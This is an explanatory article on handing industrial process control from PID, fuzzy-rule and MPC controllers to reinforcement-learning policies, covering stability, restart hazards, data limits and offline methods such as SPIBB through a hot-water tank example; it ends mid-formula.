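# Replacing existing expert controllers with learned policies in industrial plants while keeping operation stable

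## How industrial plants are controlled today

Process control is the automatic operation of industrial equipment such as boilers, furnaces, chillers, mills and chemical reactors. A controller reads measurements from the plant, compares them with target values and adjusts burners, valves and motors to close the gap. A plant's existing controller may consist of rules, feedback loops, expert systems or mathematical models. Research papers also call it the baseline, expert, prior or legacy controller. Existing controllers keep plants running, but rarely at the lowest cost the equipment allows.

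A possible replacement is a learned policy, a mapping from plant measurements to control actions that is produced by training instead of written by an engineer as rules. The usual training method is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results and gradually learns to favour the actions that score well. Because a running plant can tolerate few bad trials, the difficulty lies in handing control to the policy, and back again if necessary, while production continues. How hard this is depends on which part of the existing control system the policy takes over and what stays in place around it.

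### Feedback loops

A hot-water tank can be controlled by a single rule that turns its burner on when the water falls below 65 °C and off when it rises above 75 °C. The ten-degree gap keeps the burner from switching on and off every few seconds. The water must never exceed 85 °C. *Basic Control Modes*, a textbook chapter, calls this kind of on-off control the most rudimentary form of regulation and gives home heating as an example.

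The rule needs only one thermometer and no model of the tank, anyone can check it by reading it, and it handles both large and small draws of water if the burner is big enough. But its only input is temperature, so it can't respond to energy prices or forecasts. Suppose the tank holds 1,000 kg of water, and energy costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour until 5 p.m. and 30 cents afterwards. Heating the water from 65 to 75 °C takes about 11.6 kWh. If the water reaches 65 °C at 5:10 p.m., that heat costs about €3.50, compared with about €1.16 an hour earlier. The true saving from heating earlier is somewhat smaller, because the tank loses a little more heat through its walls. Heating the water to 80 °C before a heavy morning draw would also help, and the hard limit permits it, but the rule never heats the water that far.

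Where the burner can run at any level between off and full, engineers normally use a PID controller, short for proportional-integral-derivative. It works on the error $e(t)$, which is the setpoint (the target value) minus the measurement, and computes the control signal $u(t)$ as

$$u(t) = K\left(e(t) + \frac{1}{T_i}\int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + T_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}\right)$$

With a setpoint of 70 °C and water at 66 °C, the error is 4 degrees. The proportional term raises the burner output in proportion to that error. The integral term adds up past errors. This sum keeps changing as long as any error remains, so the loop can settle only when the error is zero. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing and lowers the burner output when the water is warming quickly. Tuning means choosing the three constants $K$, $T_i$ and $T_d$.

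Most controllers in the chemical industry are PID controllers, according to *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025), because plants mostly run near a steady state, where a linear approximation is good enough. The same paper notes that the linear theory behind PID does not suit strongly nonlinear processes, and that PID can account for limits such as a maximum reactor temperature only indirectly, through careful tuning. The International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC, 2019) surveyed its industry committee of about 80 people, and 91% of respondents rated the impact of PID control as high. No other technique on the list was rated high by more than 65%. The survey measured opinions rather than installations, but most respondents came from industry.

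A slower outer loop can also adjust the setpoint of a faster inner loop, and the layers above the basic loops work the same way.

### Supervisory control and the cement kiln

Supervisory control is the layer that chooses setpoints and switches equipment on or off, often by following a short list of rules. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical building that holds its heating setpoint at 69.8 °F (21 °C) from 7 a.m. to 10 p.m. and drops it to 60 °F overnight. Cooling plants often keep fixed setpoints for water temperature and flow, which work poorly when the weather or the load changes quickly. Google and the equipment maker Trane tested a learned policy against chiller rules of this general kind.

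Some processes are too complicated for a short list. A cement kiln is a long, slightly tilted steel tube that turns once or twice a minute while limestone and clay move slowly through it for three or four hours against a stream of hot gas. In *Method of controlling a rotary kiln during start-up*, a patent of the Danish kiln builder F. L. Smidth, Ostergaard and Gadeberg (1990) report that engineers tried from the mid-1960s to control kilns with mathematical models, with "rather disappointing" results. Meanwhile, human operators ran kilns every day from experience.

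Some of what kiln operators knew from experience was already written down in a 1972 textbook, part of which Jantzen (1998) reprints in *Fuzzy Supervisory Control*. It lists combinations of three readings and the right response to each. If the burning zone is at the right temperature but oxygen and the temperature at the back end are both low, the operator should speed up the exhaust fan and then add fuel. If all three readings are fine, the listed response is to do nothing, with the warning "do not get overconfident". An expert system is a program that stores rules like these and applies them automatically.

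Words such as "low" and "slightly" need a numerical meaning before a computer can use them. F. L. Smidth's engineers defined them using fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. The patent gives a simplified example with three rules: if oxygen is low, cut the coal feed by a medium amount; if it is OK, change nothing; if it is high, raise the feed by a medium amount. At a reading of 1.21% oxygen, "low" is true to degree 0.42, "OK" to degree 0.99 and "high" to degree 0. The program weights each rule's action by these degrees to get a cut of 0.105 tonnes of coal per hour, a figure that is not in any of the rules.

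*Intelligent control system of an industrial lime kiln process* dates the first trials of fuzzy control on a cement kiln to 1978 and the first rule-based expert system for kilns to 1982. F. L. Smidth sold its system from 1980, and according to Ostergaard and Gadeberg, such a controller could run a kiln 85 to 90% of the time. The remaining time included the hardest part, restarting after a stoppage, when a kiln runs a considerable risk of damage. Operators did this by hand, and the controller usually took over only at 70 to 100% of normal load. A rival product, LINKman, was running in 42 plants by the time of Haspel (1992) (*ABB‐LINKMAN Classic Controls Cement Kiln Like an Expert*).

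Oil refineries and petrochemical plants instead adopted model predictive control (MPC). An MPC controller uses a mathematical model to predict how the plant will respond to different series of moves, chooses the series that best meets its objective within the plant's limits, applies the first move, and repeats the calculation at the next step. The IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) describes MPC as a standard in various industries since the 1980s and cites one vendor with more than 1,000 installations. It adds that PID control has mainly a technical impact, and that significant economic gains usually require a higher layer that optimises the setpoints. A learned policy has the most to gain in that layer, but it also faces the strongest existing controllers there.

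Cement plants had begun to adopt MPC by 2004 (*Cementing success*, Process Engineering), but suppliers still disagree about whether it suits them. In *High-level control in cement production*, Schmidt and Geibel argue that liners, grinding balls, fuels and raw materials change so much that a kiln behaves differently from one day to the next. They say a model therefore stops matching the plant, and a neural network may need retraining more often than a factory can manage. They report that many companies have gone back to fuzzy rules. Both work for KIMA Process Control, which has supplied nearly 200 such rule-based systems, so they have a commercial interest in this argument. Their objection still deserves weight because it applies to learned policies at least as much as to MPC.

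ABB reports good results in the same industry with a competing product built on MPC. Its *Japanese cement company Tokuyama reports productivity and efficiency gains on multiple mills*, carried by Automation.com on 4 September 2026, describes a trial on one grinding mill in 2024 and installations on six more since. It reports that throughput rose by 3%, power use per tonne fell by 3%, and the mills ran automatically more than 90% of the time. At a Nippon Steel cement plant in Hokkaido, the same product cut heat use per tonne by 2.2% and manual interventions by about 80%, according to ABB's *Nippon Steel cement plant reports energy and quality improvements*. ABB carried out the Nippon Steel evaluation itself, and neither announcement gives enough detail to check the figures independently. They do show that plants are still buying conventional advanced controllers. A learned policy may therefore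 have to outperform a recent MPC system, which is much harder than outperforming a simple controller such as a thermostat.

### Operators and interlocks

Human operators supervise all of these controllers. Jantzen places the operator above the high-level controller, with the authority to switch it on or off. In one arrangement he describes, the older PID loops stay installed, and the operator decides hour by hour whether the loops or the newer controller will do better. Operators also respond to alarms. HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, assumes in its guidance that even in a well-designed system an operator will fail to take the correct action about one time in ten, and it accepts one in a hundred as the lowest failure rate anyone can claim.

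For that reason, hazardous equipment also has protection that does not depend on the controller or the operator. HSE distinguishes trips, which detect that the plant has passed a safe limit and force it back to a safe state, from interlocks, which block dangerous commands. Engineers often use "interlock" for both. On the tank, a separate thermostat with its own sensor would shut the fuel valve at 85 °C and keep it shut until someone resets it. HSE wants such systems to be sufficiently independent of the controller, because a fault in a shared sensor or power supply could disable both at once. The same devices are the last layer of protection when a learner runs the plant.

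### Two meanings of stable operation

Control theorists and plant operators mean different things by stable operation. In the mathematical sense, a plant and its controller are stable if disturbances die out. Suppose the temperature error is multiplied by a constant factor $a$ each minute, so that $e_{t+1} = a\,e_t$. With $a = 0.8$, an error of 5 degrees falls to 4, then 3.2, and continues toward zero. With $a = 1.1$, it grows until something stops it. ABB's *Advanced process control for cement process optimization* describes the rotary kiln as "intrinsically unstable", with long delays and large disturbances, so a kiln needs continual correction from its controller or operator.

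For the operator, stable operation means that the product stays within specification, the plant respects its limits, and nothing forces an unplanned stop. Jantzen measures steadiness by how far the key readings stray from target:

$$\text{deviation} = \sqrt{\text{std}^2 + (\text{setpoint} - \text{average})^2}$$

Here std is the standard deviation of the readings. A tank that averages 72 °C against a setpoint of 70 °C, with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C, scores 2.5. Steady operation is worth money because a plant that fluctuates must keep a safety margin from its limits. Jantzen's example is a waste incinerator, which burns more waste at higher temperatures. If it gets too hot, material builds up on the furnace walls, and in severe cases the plant has to stop for cleaning. The steadier the temperature, the closer the furnace can run to the upper limit.

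One kind of stability does not guarantee the other. Under its on-off rule, the tank cycles between roughly 65 and 75 °C indefinitely, which its owner finds acceptable. A PID loop with the wrong setpoint might return the water to 50 °C after every disturbance, which is mathematically stable but not hot enough for the owner's shower. A claim that a learned policy "keeps the plant stable" is therefore hard to judge without knowing which kind of stability was tested.

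### Reinforcement learning in plant terms

RL treats control as a sequence of steps, each with the same few ingredients.

| Term | Meaning | On the hot-water tank |
|---|---|---|
| State, $s$ | What the policy receives as input | Water temperature, time, energy price, expected demand |
| Action, $a$ | What the policy chooses | Burner on or off for the next ten minutes |
| Reward, $r$ | A number that scores what followed | Minus the energy cost, minus a penalty if the water is too cool |
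| Policy | The mapping from states to actions | At present, the rule with thresholds at 65 and 75 °C |
| Exploration | Choosing actions with uncertain effects in order to learn from them | Leaving the burner off at 64 °C to find out whether the water lasts until energy is cheap |

Training aims to make the return as large as possible. The return is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

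$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}, \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how far ahead the policy effectively plans. With ten-minute steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, a saving twelve hours away counts just under half as much as an immediate one. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it counts about one two-thousandth as much, so the policy would gain almost nothing by preparing for tomorrow's prices.

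Many RL methods also train a critic, a function $Q(s, a)$ that estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. The algorithm then shifts the policy towards actions with high estimated values. These estimates are reliable only where data exist. If the burner has never fired at 80 °C, the critic's value for doing so is a guess. The term "learner" means the policy together with the algorithm that is still changing it.

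Process engineers often write the problem with costs in place of rewards. In *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) minimise the expected sum of costs over a fixed number of steps. They also require the state to stay within its permitted region at each step with probability at least $1 - \delta$, a condition that is important in plants and missing from the return formula above. For the tank's 85 °C limit, $\delta$ should be zero. Bloor and colleagues also warn that standard RL does not inherently provide stability in the mathematical sense or the ability to hold a setpoint without a lasting offset, which the integral term of a PID controller provides.

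### Moving actuators or choosing setpoints

Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues list four ways to use a learner in a building's control system: it can tune the constants of a PID loop, replace the loop and drive the equipment directly, work alongside MPC, or choose setpoints and schedules. The main difference between driving the equipment and choosing setpoints is the effect a mistake can have.

A learner that controls the tank's actuator directly decides every ten minutes whether the burner fires. If its program crashes with the burner on, the water heats until the interlock trips. A learner that only chooses setpoints would instead adjust the two thresholds that the old rule uses to switch the burner. It might raise them at four o'clock, for example, because energy prices go up at five. If this program crashes, the thresholds stay where they were and the old rule keeps switching the burner.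 An engineer can also restrict the thresholds to a safe range in advance. However, a learner that only chooses setpoints cannot fix a badly tuned control loop.

*Reinforcement Learning Fuels the Rise of Adaptive Controllers* (Electronic Design, 2026) describes learners that drive actuators directly as "rarely acceptable" in safety-critical plants. The article gives no count to support this, but its reasoning applies to the tank. RL also has the most to add in choosing setpoints, though this depends on how fast the plant responds relative to price changes. Bloor and colleagues note that when a process settles much faster than prices change, each setpoint is a separate optimisation problem and simpler methods are enough. RL becomes necessary when the plant and the prices change on similar timescales, as they do with a tank that holds its heat for hours, because heat bought now changes what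 the plant needs to buy later.

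## Why a plant cannot stop while a controller learns

Researchers develop most RL algorithms on simulated tasks, which a computer can restart without loss. When a simulated robot falls over, the program stands it up again and starts a new attempt, called an episode. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) gave each algorithm 30,000 episodes to learn such tasks. Nobody can train a controller that way on a plant that has to deliver hot water, cement or petrol every day.

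### No resets

*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned policy that ran the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt. The task has no end state. If the water temperature leaves its permitted range, the old rules take over until it returns, and the policy then resumes from the plant's current state. The same would happen with the hot-water tank. If a learner lets the water cool to 50 °C by 7 a.m., it has to make its next decision from that temperature, with a household waiting to shower. It can't go back to midnight and try a different action under the same conditions.

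The closest thing a plant has to a reset is a trip followed by a restart, and restarts are dangerous. In a 2018 digest, the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board describes start-ups and shutdowns as "significantly more hazardous" than normal operation. The digest cites a finding by the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, that incidents occur five times more often during start-up than during normal operation, and a 2010 study of refineries which found that 50% of incidents occurred during start-ups, shutdowns and other infrequent events.

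The first of these figures is old and ambiguous. CCPS published it in 1995 from a 1992 review of large property losses, although *Be Smart* (2020), restart guidance from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, still repeated it. The digest also does not specify whether "five times" compares numbers of incidents or incidents per hour. If a plant spent 2% of its time starting up and the hourly rate were five times higher during start-up, only about 9% of incidents would happen during start-up. But CCPS also attributes a majority of incidents to start-up, so the hourly risk must be far more than five times higher, unless plants spend much more than 2% of their time starting up.

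*The Hazards of Transient Operations* (Clarke, 2022) cites a 2016 analysis of major insurance losses in the oil, gas and petrochemical industries. Failures in operations were the main cause of 57% of the losses, and 63% of those happened while a plant was starting up, shutting down, switching equipment or otherwise changing state. Start-up was by far the most common trigger. One reason is that operators have to establish stable flows, levels, temperatures and pressures at the same time, with many automatic systems under manual control (CSB, 2005). Clarke adds that plants now run so long between stoppages that an operator may go years without experiencing one. If a learning controller trips the plant, the operators therefore have to carry out a difficult restart that they rarely practise.

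Changing the control system can make a restart riskier. In 2008, an explosion killed two people at a Bayer CropScience pesticide plant in West Virginia while the company was restarting a unit after a control-system upgrade. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the company had not tested and calibrated the equipment before the restart, and had not adequately trained operators on the new system.

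These statistics come from plants that handle flammable or toxic materials, and several of the accidents they count followed planned maintenance, so they do not measure the danger of restarting after a controller's mistake. When a chiller trips in an office building, the offices mostly just get warm, but in a refinery, a learner that causes even one extra trip a year adds a serious hazard.

### Too few decisions

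Suppose a learner makes one decision every five minutes, as Google's did in its trials with Trane. Training runs on simulated benchmarks often last a million steps or more. On a single plant, that would take

$$\frac{24 \times 60}{5} = 288 \text{ decisions per day}, \qquad \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{288} \approx 3{,}472 \text{ days} \approx 9.5 \text{ years}.$$

The Darmstadt policy acted every three minutes, which shortens the wait to 5.7 years. At one day per episode, the 30,000 episodes in the robot experiments would take 82 years. A thousand copies of a simulation can run at once, but an owner usually has only one plant of a given kind.

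Reading the sensors more often would not help much. A tank of water barely changes temperature in a second, so 300 readings in five minutes contain little more information than one. Lademann and colleagues also point out that shorter steps make planning harder, because the same afternoon then requires many more decisions.

Owners want results much sooner. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru et al., 2022) reports that building managers expected the learner to match the existing rules within a few weeks. Three weeks allows 6,048 decisions, or 0.6% of a million. *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (Pan, Petsagkourakis et al., 2020) concludes that learning directly on a plant from a random starting policy would need "prohibitive amounts of data".

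A million steps is customary in benchmarks, but it is not a minimum. Luo and colleagues trained useful models on roughly 10,000 examples a month, partly because cooling engineers helped them choose which measurements mattered. But the decisions a plant allows also teach less than simulated ones, because a learner can try anything in a simulator. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) explains that exploratory actions on a plant "do not come for free". The learner therefore has to stay close to normal operation, and its data cover only a small part of what the plant could do.

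### Effects that arrive late

If a learner changes the feed of a cement kiln at noon, the result appears at three or four o'clock, after another 36 to 48 decisions made five minutes apart. The algorithm then has to work out which decision caused the result.

Dulac-Arnold and Levine's team measured how much different delays hurt two leading algorithms on simulated robots. Performance fell as delays to actions or measurements grew to 20 steps. Delaying the reward did much less damage. On most tasks, performance dropped significantly only when the reward delay approached 100 steps, though on the hardest task, a walking humanoid, it fell quickly. The results suggest that slow sensors and valves are a bigger problem than delayed rewards, at least when it is fairly clear which action earned the reward, which it often isn't in a plant with dozens of connected machines.

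Actions on the same plant can also take effect at very different speeds. In the cooling trials, a new water flow rate took effect within about five minutes. The order in which the chillers switched on could change only every few weeks, because the plant had to balance their running hours over that time. Luo and colleagues did not let the learner control this order.

Wear builds up even more slowly, and no later action can undo it. The manufacturer of the combined heat and power units in Darmstadt specifies an average run of at least three hours, because frequent starts wear the units out. A learner that starts and stops such a unit every twenty minutes may cut this month's energy bill but bring forward a major repair by a year. Engineers can subtract a penalty from the reward for each start, but they have to guess what a start costs.

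### A plant that changes

The plant changes while the learner collects data from it. Luo and colleagues describe how mineral scale, biofilms, dirt and corrosion build up on a chiller's heat exchangers and reduce its performance over months or years. Cleaning them restores the efficiency immediately. Temperature sensors also drift from their correct readings until a technician recalibrates them. During the trials, engineers changed the software that passed the learner's commands to the equipment several times.

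Each change makes some of the older data misleading. If the tank's thermometer drifts until it reads two degrees low, water at a displayed 84 °C is really at 86 °C, above the hard limit. The separate interlock sensor would shut off the fuel, but nothing in the learner's records would explain the shutoff. The learner might then learn to avoid 84 °C and still avoid it after a technician had fixed the thermometer.

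Raw materials also change, as KIMA's engineers objected about cement kilns. Lademann and colleagues add new equipment and new electricity tariffs, and warn that such changes may require retraining, usually with a new search for suitable algorithm settings. If a learner needed 9.5 years of data, the plant would therefore change several times during that period, and the earlier data would describe a plant that no longer existed in the same form.

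### Rules nobody has written down

An existing controller follows some rules its owner has never had to state. On the tank, the gap between the two thresholds keeps the burner from switching rapidly. A learner told only to keep the water between 65 and 85 °C as cheaply as possible might switch the burner every ten minutes. The owner would hear it and object immediately, but probably wouldn't have thought to forbid it in advance.

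Luo and colleagues ran into this problem with professional building managers, who could tell whether a situation was acceptable but struggled to list every rule beforehand and had never needed to express the rules mathematically. The list eventually grew to more than 80 constraints. One temperature limit was a formula containing six other quantities, some of which the managers could change. Sometimes the constraints conflicted and left the learner with no permitted action. The old control rules also broke some of the new constraints, because the written limits were tighter than normal practice.

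Old records are not enough to teach a learner what it must not do, because they contain few examples of it. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester note that safety violations are rare in a system's logs because the existing controller avoids them.

A learner may violate even a clearly written limit. Bloor and colleagues distinguish statistical safety, which keeps violations low on average, from hard safety, which allows no violations at any step. They also distinguish safety during training from safety after it. Process plants typically need hard safety in both phases, but standard constrained RL mainly provides statistical safety for the finished policy. A learner that controls the tank and decides every ten minutes makes 144 decisions a day. If it exceeds the temperature limit at one step in a thousand, it does so about once a week.

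### Responsibility and trust

The company that runs a plant is held responsible when something goes wrong. The US Environmental Protection Agency's alert *Risk of Chemical Accidents During Process Startup* (2021) lists legal duties for sites that hold large amounts of extremely hazardous substances, including clear operating instructions, staff training and a safety review before start-up. DuPont paid a $3.1 million penalty after a leak during start-up and troubleshooting killed four employees at its Texas plant in 2014.

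A controller that keeps changing as it learns is hard to fit into this system. The CSB recommends that companies analyse changes to equipment and procedures before making them, and authorise each change at a level that matches its risk. Luo and colleagues retrained their model every day, which would produce about 90 versions over a three-month trial. Neither agency explains whether a retrained controller counts as a new change, so a company would have to decide whether its engineers review every new version or, far more practically, a fixed set of limits that every version must obey.

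Operators also have to be willing to leave the learner switched on. Lademann and colleagues warn that even a policy that performs well may lose operators' support if it runs the plant very differently from the familiar rules. Clarke recommends that companies never penalise operators for shutting down a unit when they find the situation too ambiguous. Exploration creates ambiguity by design. An operator who can't tell whether an odd fan speed is a trial or a fault is right to take back control, but doing so ends the trial.

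Trust also matters before the learned policy makes its first live decision. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester observe that system owners usually set a minimum performance and often decide whether to grant access based on the initial policy. Owners are unlikely to accept six months of poor control on the promise that the policy will improve.

### What learning costs

The cost of learning on a plant is the performance that the owner gives up compared with leaving the existing controller in charge. After $N$ decisions, the summed shortfall is

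$$S_N = \sum_{t=1}^{N}\left(r_t^{\text{existing}} - r_t^{\text{learner}}\right)$$

where $r_t^{\text{learner}}$ is the reward the plant actually earned at step $t$, and $r_t^{\text{existing}}$ is what the existing controller would have earned over the same period. A positive total means that learning has cost the owner money so far.

Suppose the tank costs €12 a day to heat under its old rule. With a learner, heating costs €15 a day for the first ten days, €13 for the next ten, and €11 from then on. The total extra cost reaches €40 on day 20 and then falls by €1 a day, so the owner breaks even on day 60. If the thermometer starts to drift or energy prices change on day 40, the owner may start losing money again before recovering the first loss.

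Dulac-Arnold and Levine's team use a similar measure called regret. They compare each episode's return with that of the best policy any of their algorithms found, add up the differences until learning settles down, and divide by the best policy's average return. The result is roughly the number of good episodes lost during learning. For a plant owner, the existing controller is a more useful comparison. If heating a tank costs €12 a day with the existing controller, €11 with the learner and €10 with the best possible policy, the learner has a regret of €1 a day even though it saves the owner €1 a day. The team also found that some episodes still fell below the best policy's level after learning had settled, so losses can continue when the learning curve looks flat.

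On the real heating network in Darmstadt, a policy already trained in simulation scored a reward of −297 over three days, against −95 for the old rules. The comparison is rough because the two runs began with the plant in different states. An untrained policy would probably have done much worse.

The shortfall has two weaknesses as a measure. First, nobody can run both controllers on the same plant at the same time, so the existing controller's reward is always an estimate. Second, a single terrible day can add as much to the sum as many slightly expensive ones. A €40 loss spread over 20 days is tolerable, but a tank that overheats once is not, even if the energy bill that day was low. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester therefore recommend counting the violations of each safety constraint separately, both during and after training.

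### The nine challenges since 2019

Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, of Google and DeepMind, collected most of these difficulties into a list of nine challenges in 2019. With a larger team, they restated the list in a 2020 paper, published in a journal in 2021, and built simulated tasks to test algorithms against the challenges. When they combined several challenges in one task, two of the strongest algorithms of the time failed quickly, even when each challenge was mild.

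Algorithms have improved since then, but most of the list still applies to industrial plants. The assessments below are based mainly on the October 2025 survey by Bloor and colleagues and the May 2026 Darmstadt work.

| Challenge in the 2019 list | Position in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|
| Learning from fixed records of another controller | Partly eased. Several projects have trained on plant records, but predicting a new policy's performance from records alone is still unreliable. |
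| Learning from few samples on the real system | Still binds. |
| Many measurements and many possible actions | Eased where engineers simplify the choices. The Darmstadt policy picked one of three settings for each of four devices, which makes 81 combinations. |
| Safety constraints | Still binds, especially during training. |
| Hidden or changing conditions | Still binds. Three temperature sensors in a storage tank do not show exactly how much heat it holds. |
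| Unclear or conflicting rewards | Still binds. Wear and reliable supply have no direct price. |
| Operators who want explanations | Still binds. |
| Decisions within the time available | Rarely binds in slow plants, where a computer has minutes to choose. |
| Delays in sensors, actuators or rewards | Still binds, particularly where stored heat pays off hours later. |

The challenges that have eased are mostly computational, and engineers can reduce them with faster computers or a simpler set of actions. The rest come from the plant and the people around it, so a better learning algorithm can only partly solve them.

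### When some live learning is possible

Learning on a working plant is still possible. Slow thermal processes are the most promising case, because mistakes develop slowly enough to correct. Suppose the tank has a 14 kW burner, which raises the water temperature by about 2 °C in ten minutes. If a learner wrongly leaves the burner on at 75 °C, it makes four more decisions before the water reaches 85 °C. It can switch the burner off at any of them, or a simple rule could switch it off at 80 °C.

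Luo and colleagues tested a learner that ran two real cooling plants on alternate days. It used less energy than the existing rules, even though some of its actions were exploratory. Bloor and colleagues describe a learned policy that controlled the acidity of an open photobioreactor, a system for growing algae. The policy first learned to copy a PID controller, then continued training every day on the real process. It followed the target more closely with smaller control efforts. Lademann and colleagues consider online learning feasible on their own heating network if the method explores safely and needs little data.

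However, a process that changes slowly also produces new information slowly. Each mistake does less damage, but the learner keeps making mistakes for longer. Other plants leave no time to correct a mistake. At the Williams olefins plant in Louisiana in 2013, a heat exchanger exploded three minutes after hot water began flowing into it, according to Clarke. The explosion killed two people. A controller that acts every five minutes might not have made any decision in that time.

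A learner can instead make its worst mistakes in a good simulator and arrive at the plant with a reasonable policy. Pan and colleagues recommend copying the existing controller if possible, then training on a model of the process, and only then continuing to learn on the plant. The Darmstadt shortfall arose even after training on a simulator that engineers had calibrated with real measurements, so this preparation reduces the shortfall during live learning but does not eliminate it.

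## Learning from records and simulators before taking control

A policy can learn a good deal before it controls the plant, either from records of the existing controller running it or by practising on a simulator. Most plants already have the records because their control systems log measurements and commands. A simulator takes much more work to build, but it lets the policy try actions that no owner would allow on the real equipment.

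### Copying the existing controller

The simplest use of records is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to imitate the existing controller. Each record contains a state $s_i$ and the action $a_i$ that the controller took in it. Training adjusts the policy $\pi$ until its actions come as close as possible to the recorded ones:

$$\min_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left\lVert \pi(s_i) - a_i \right\rVert^2$$

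The formula contains no reward, so the policy learns what the controller did and not whether it was a good idea.

A learned copy of the hot-water tank's rule can go wrong if the records leave something out, even though the rule is simple and a year of ten-minute decisions gives 52,560 records. Between 65 and 75 °C, the rule leaves the burner as it was, so the right action at 70 °C depends on whether the burner is already on. Suppose the records list only the temperature with each decision, and the tank takes 50 minutes to heat up and five hours to cool down. Most records at 70 °C then show the burner off, so a copy that picks the more common action at each temperature chooses off too. This copy lights the burner at 65 °C and turns it off ten minutes later, at about 67 °C. It matches almost 90% of the recorded decisions but starts the burner about five times as often as the rule does.

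Even a perfect copy performs no better than the controller it imitates, so it is useful only as a starting point for further training, as in the photobioreactor that Bloor and colleagues describe. Pan and colleagues overstate the safety of this approach when they write that starting from a copy would "ensure that safety violations do not occur in the real plant". A small error in the copy can take the plant into a state that the records don't contain, where the copy has no example to imitate. Any further training also moves the policy away from the controller whose safety record the owner was relying on.

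### Why offline learning overrates missing actions

Offline RL uses the rewards in the records as well as the actions, so it can in principle find a policy that is better than the one that produced them. Many methods train a critic $Q(s,a)$ by moving its estimate for each recorded step towards a target:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

Here $r$ is the recorded reward, $s'$ is the state that followed, and the last term is the value of the best action available in that state. Taking the maximum is a problem because it covers every possible action in $s'$, including ones that nobody has tried.

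Suppose the tank is at 75 °C an hour before energy prices rise. The records contain hundreds of cases in which the burner was off in this state and none in which it was on. Say both actions actually lead to future costs of €4. The critic estimates the cost of "off" accurately but must extrapolate the cost of "on" from cooler water. If that estimate is €5.50, the maximum selects "off" and the error has no effect. If it is €2.50, the maximum selects "on", and training spreads the imaginary saving of €1.50 to all the earlier states that lead to this one. A learner on the live plant would eventually fire the burner, pay €4 and correct its estimate, but an offline learner never gets that correction. *HOFLON* (Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz, 2025) notes that the usual remedies from online RL, such as keeping two separate value estimates, reduce this overestimation of value only slightly.

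An action that appears only once or twice in the records can be as misleading as one that never appears. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) demonstrated this on a simulated grid with 25 squares and four moves, each of which sometimes went in the wrong direction. The existing policy scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. Over 100,000 rounds of generating records and training policies on them, plain offline RL improved on the existing policy on average, but fairly often it produced a catastrophic one, sometimes even from very large sets of records. The existing policy made some moves so rarely that a single lucky outcome could make a bad move look excellent. A plant owner usually has one set of records and installs one policy, so a good average over thousands of attempts gives little assurance that the installed policy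 will perform well.

Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), a method from 2021, avoids the problem by never asking the critic about an action that is missing from the records. In place of the maximum, it estimates how good a state is from the recorded actions alone, leaning towards the better ones. For each record it computes $u$, the value of the recorded action minus the current estimate for the state, and minimises

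$$L = \left|\tau - \mathbb{1}(u<0)\right| u^2$$

where $\mathbb{1}(u<0)$ is 1 if $u$ is negative and 0 otherwise. With $\tau = 0.5$, the result is the ordinary average. With $\tau = 0.9$, an estimate that is too low costs nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount. If half the recorded actions in some state saved nothing and the other half saved €1, the average saving is €0.50, but IQL's estimate is €0.90. IQL then clones the recorded actions as before, except that actions with above-average results get more weight. The resulting policy stays close to what the plant has already experienced, which also limits how much it can improve.

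### Keeping the old action where records are thin

Laroche and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft Research, built the existing controller into the solution. Their method, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), counts how often each action appears in each state. Where the count $N(s,a)$ is below a chosen threshold $N_\wedge$, the new policy keeps the existing controller's probability of taking that action:

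$$\pi(a \mid s) = \pi_b(a \mid s) \quad \text{if } N(s,a) < N_\wedge$$

Here $\pi_b$ is the existing controller. All the remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those with enough records.

Suppose operators manually set the tank's burner to off, half or full power. The records contain 200 occasions when the water was at 70 °C at four o'clock, and the threshold is 50.

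| Burner | Times recorded | Operators' choice | Estimated future cost | Plain offline RL | SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 120 | 60% | €3.00 | 0% | 0% |
| Half | 60 | 30% | €2.60 | 0% | 90% |
| Full | 20 | 10% | €1.90 | 100% | 10% |

Plain offline RL always chooses full power because it has the lowest estimated cost, although that estimate rests on 20 occasions. SPIBB keeps full power at the operators' 10% and moves the other 90% to half power, the cheaper of the two well-recorded settings. If the estimated cost of full power were €3.50 instead, SPIBB would still use it 10% of the time. A variant of the method can lower the probability of a rarely recorded action but never raise it, so in that case it would drop full power altogether. The variant has no proof of safety, but it was safer than SPIBB in most of the team's experiments.

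The original version does come with a proof. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy falls short of the existing one by no more than

$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\log\frac{2|S||A|2^{|S|}}{\delta}} \;-\; \text{estimated improvement}$$

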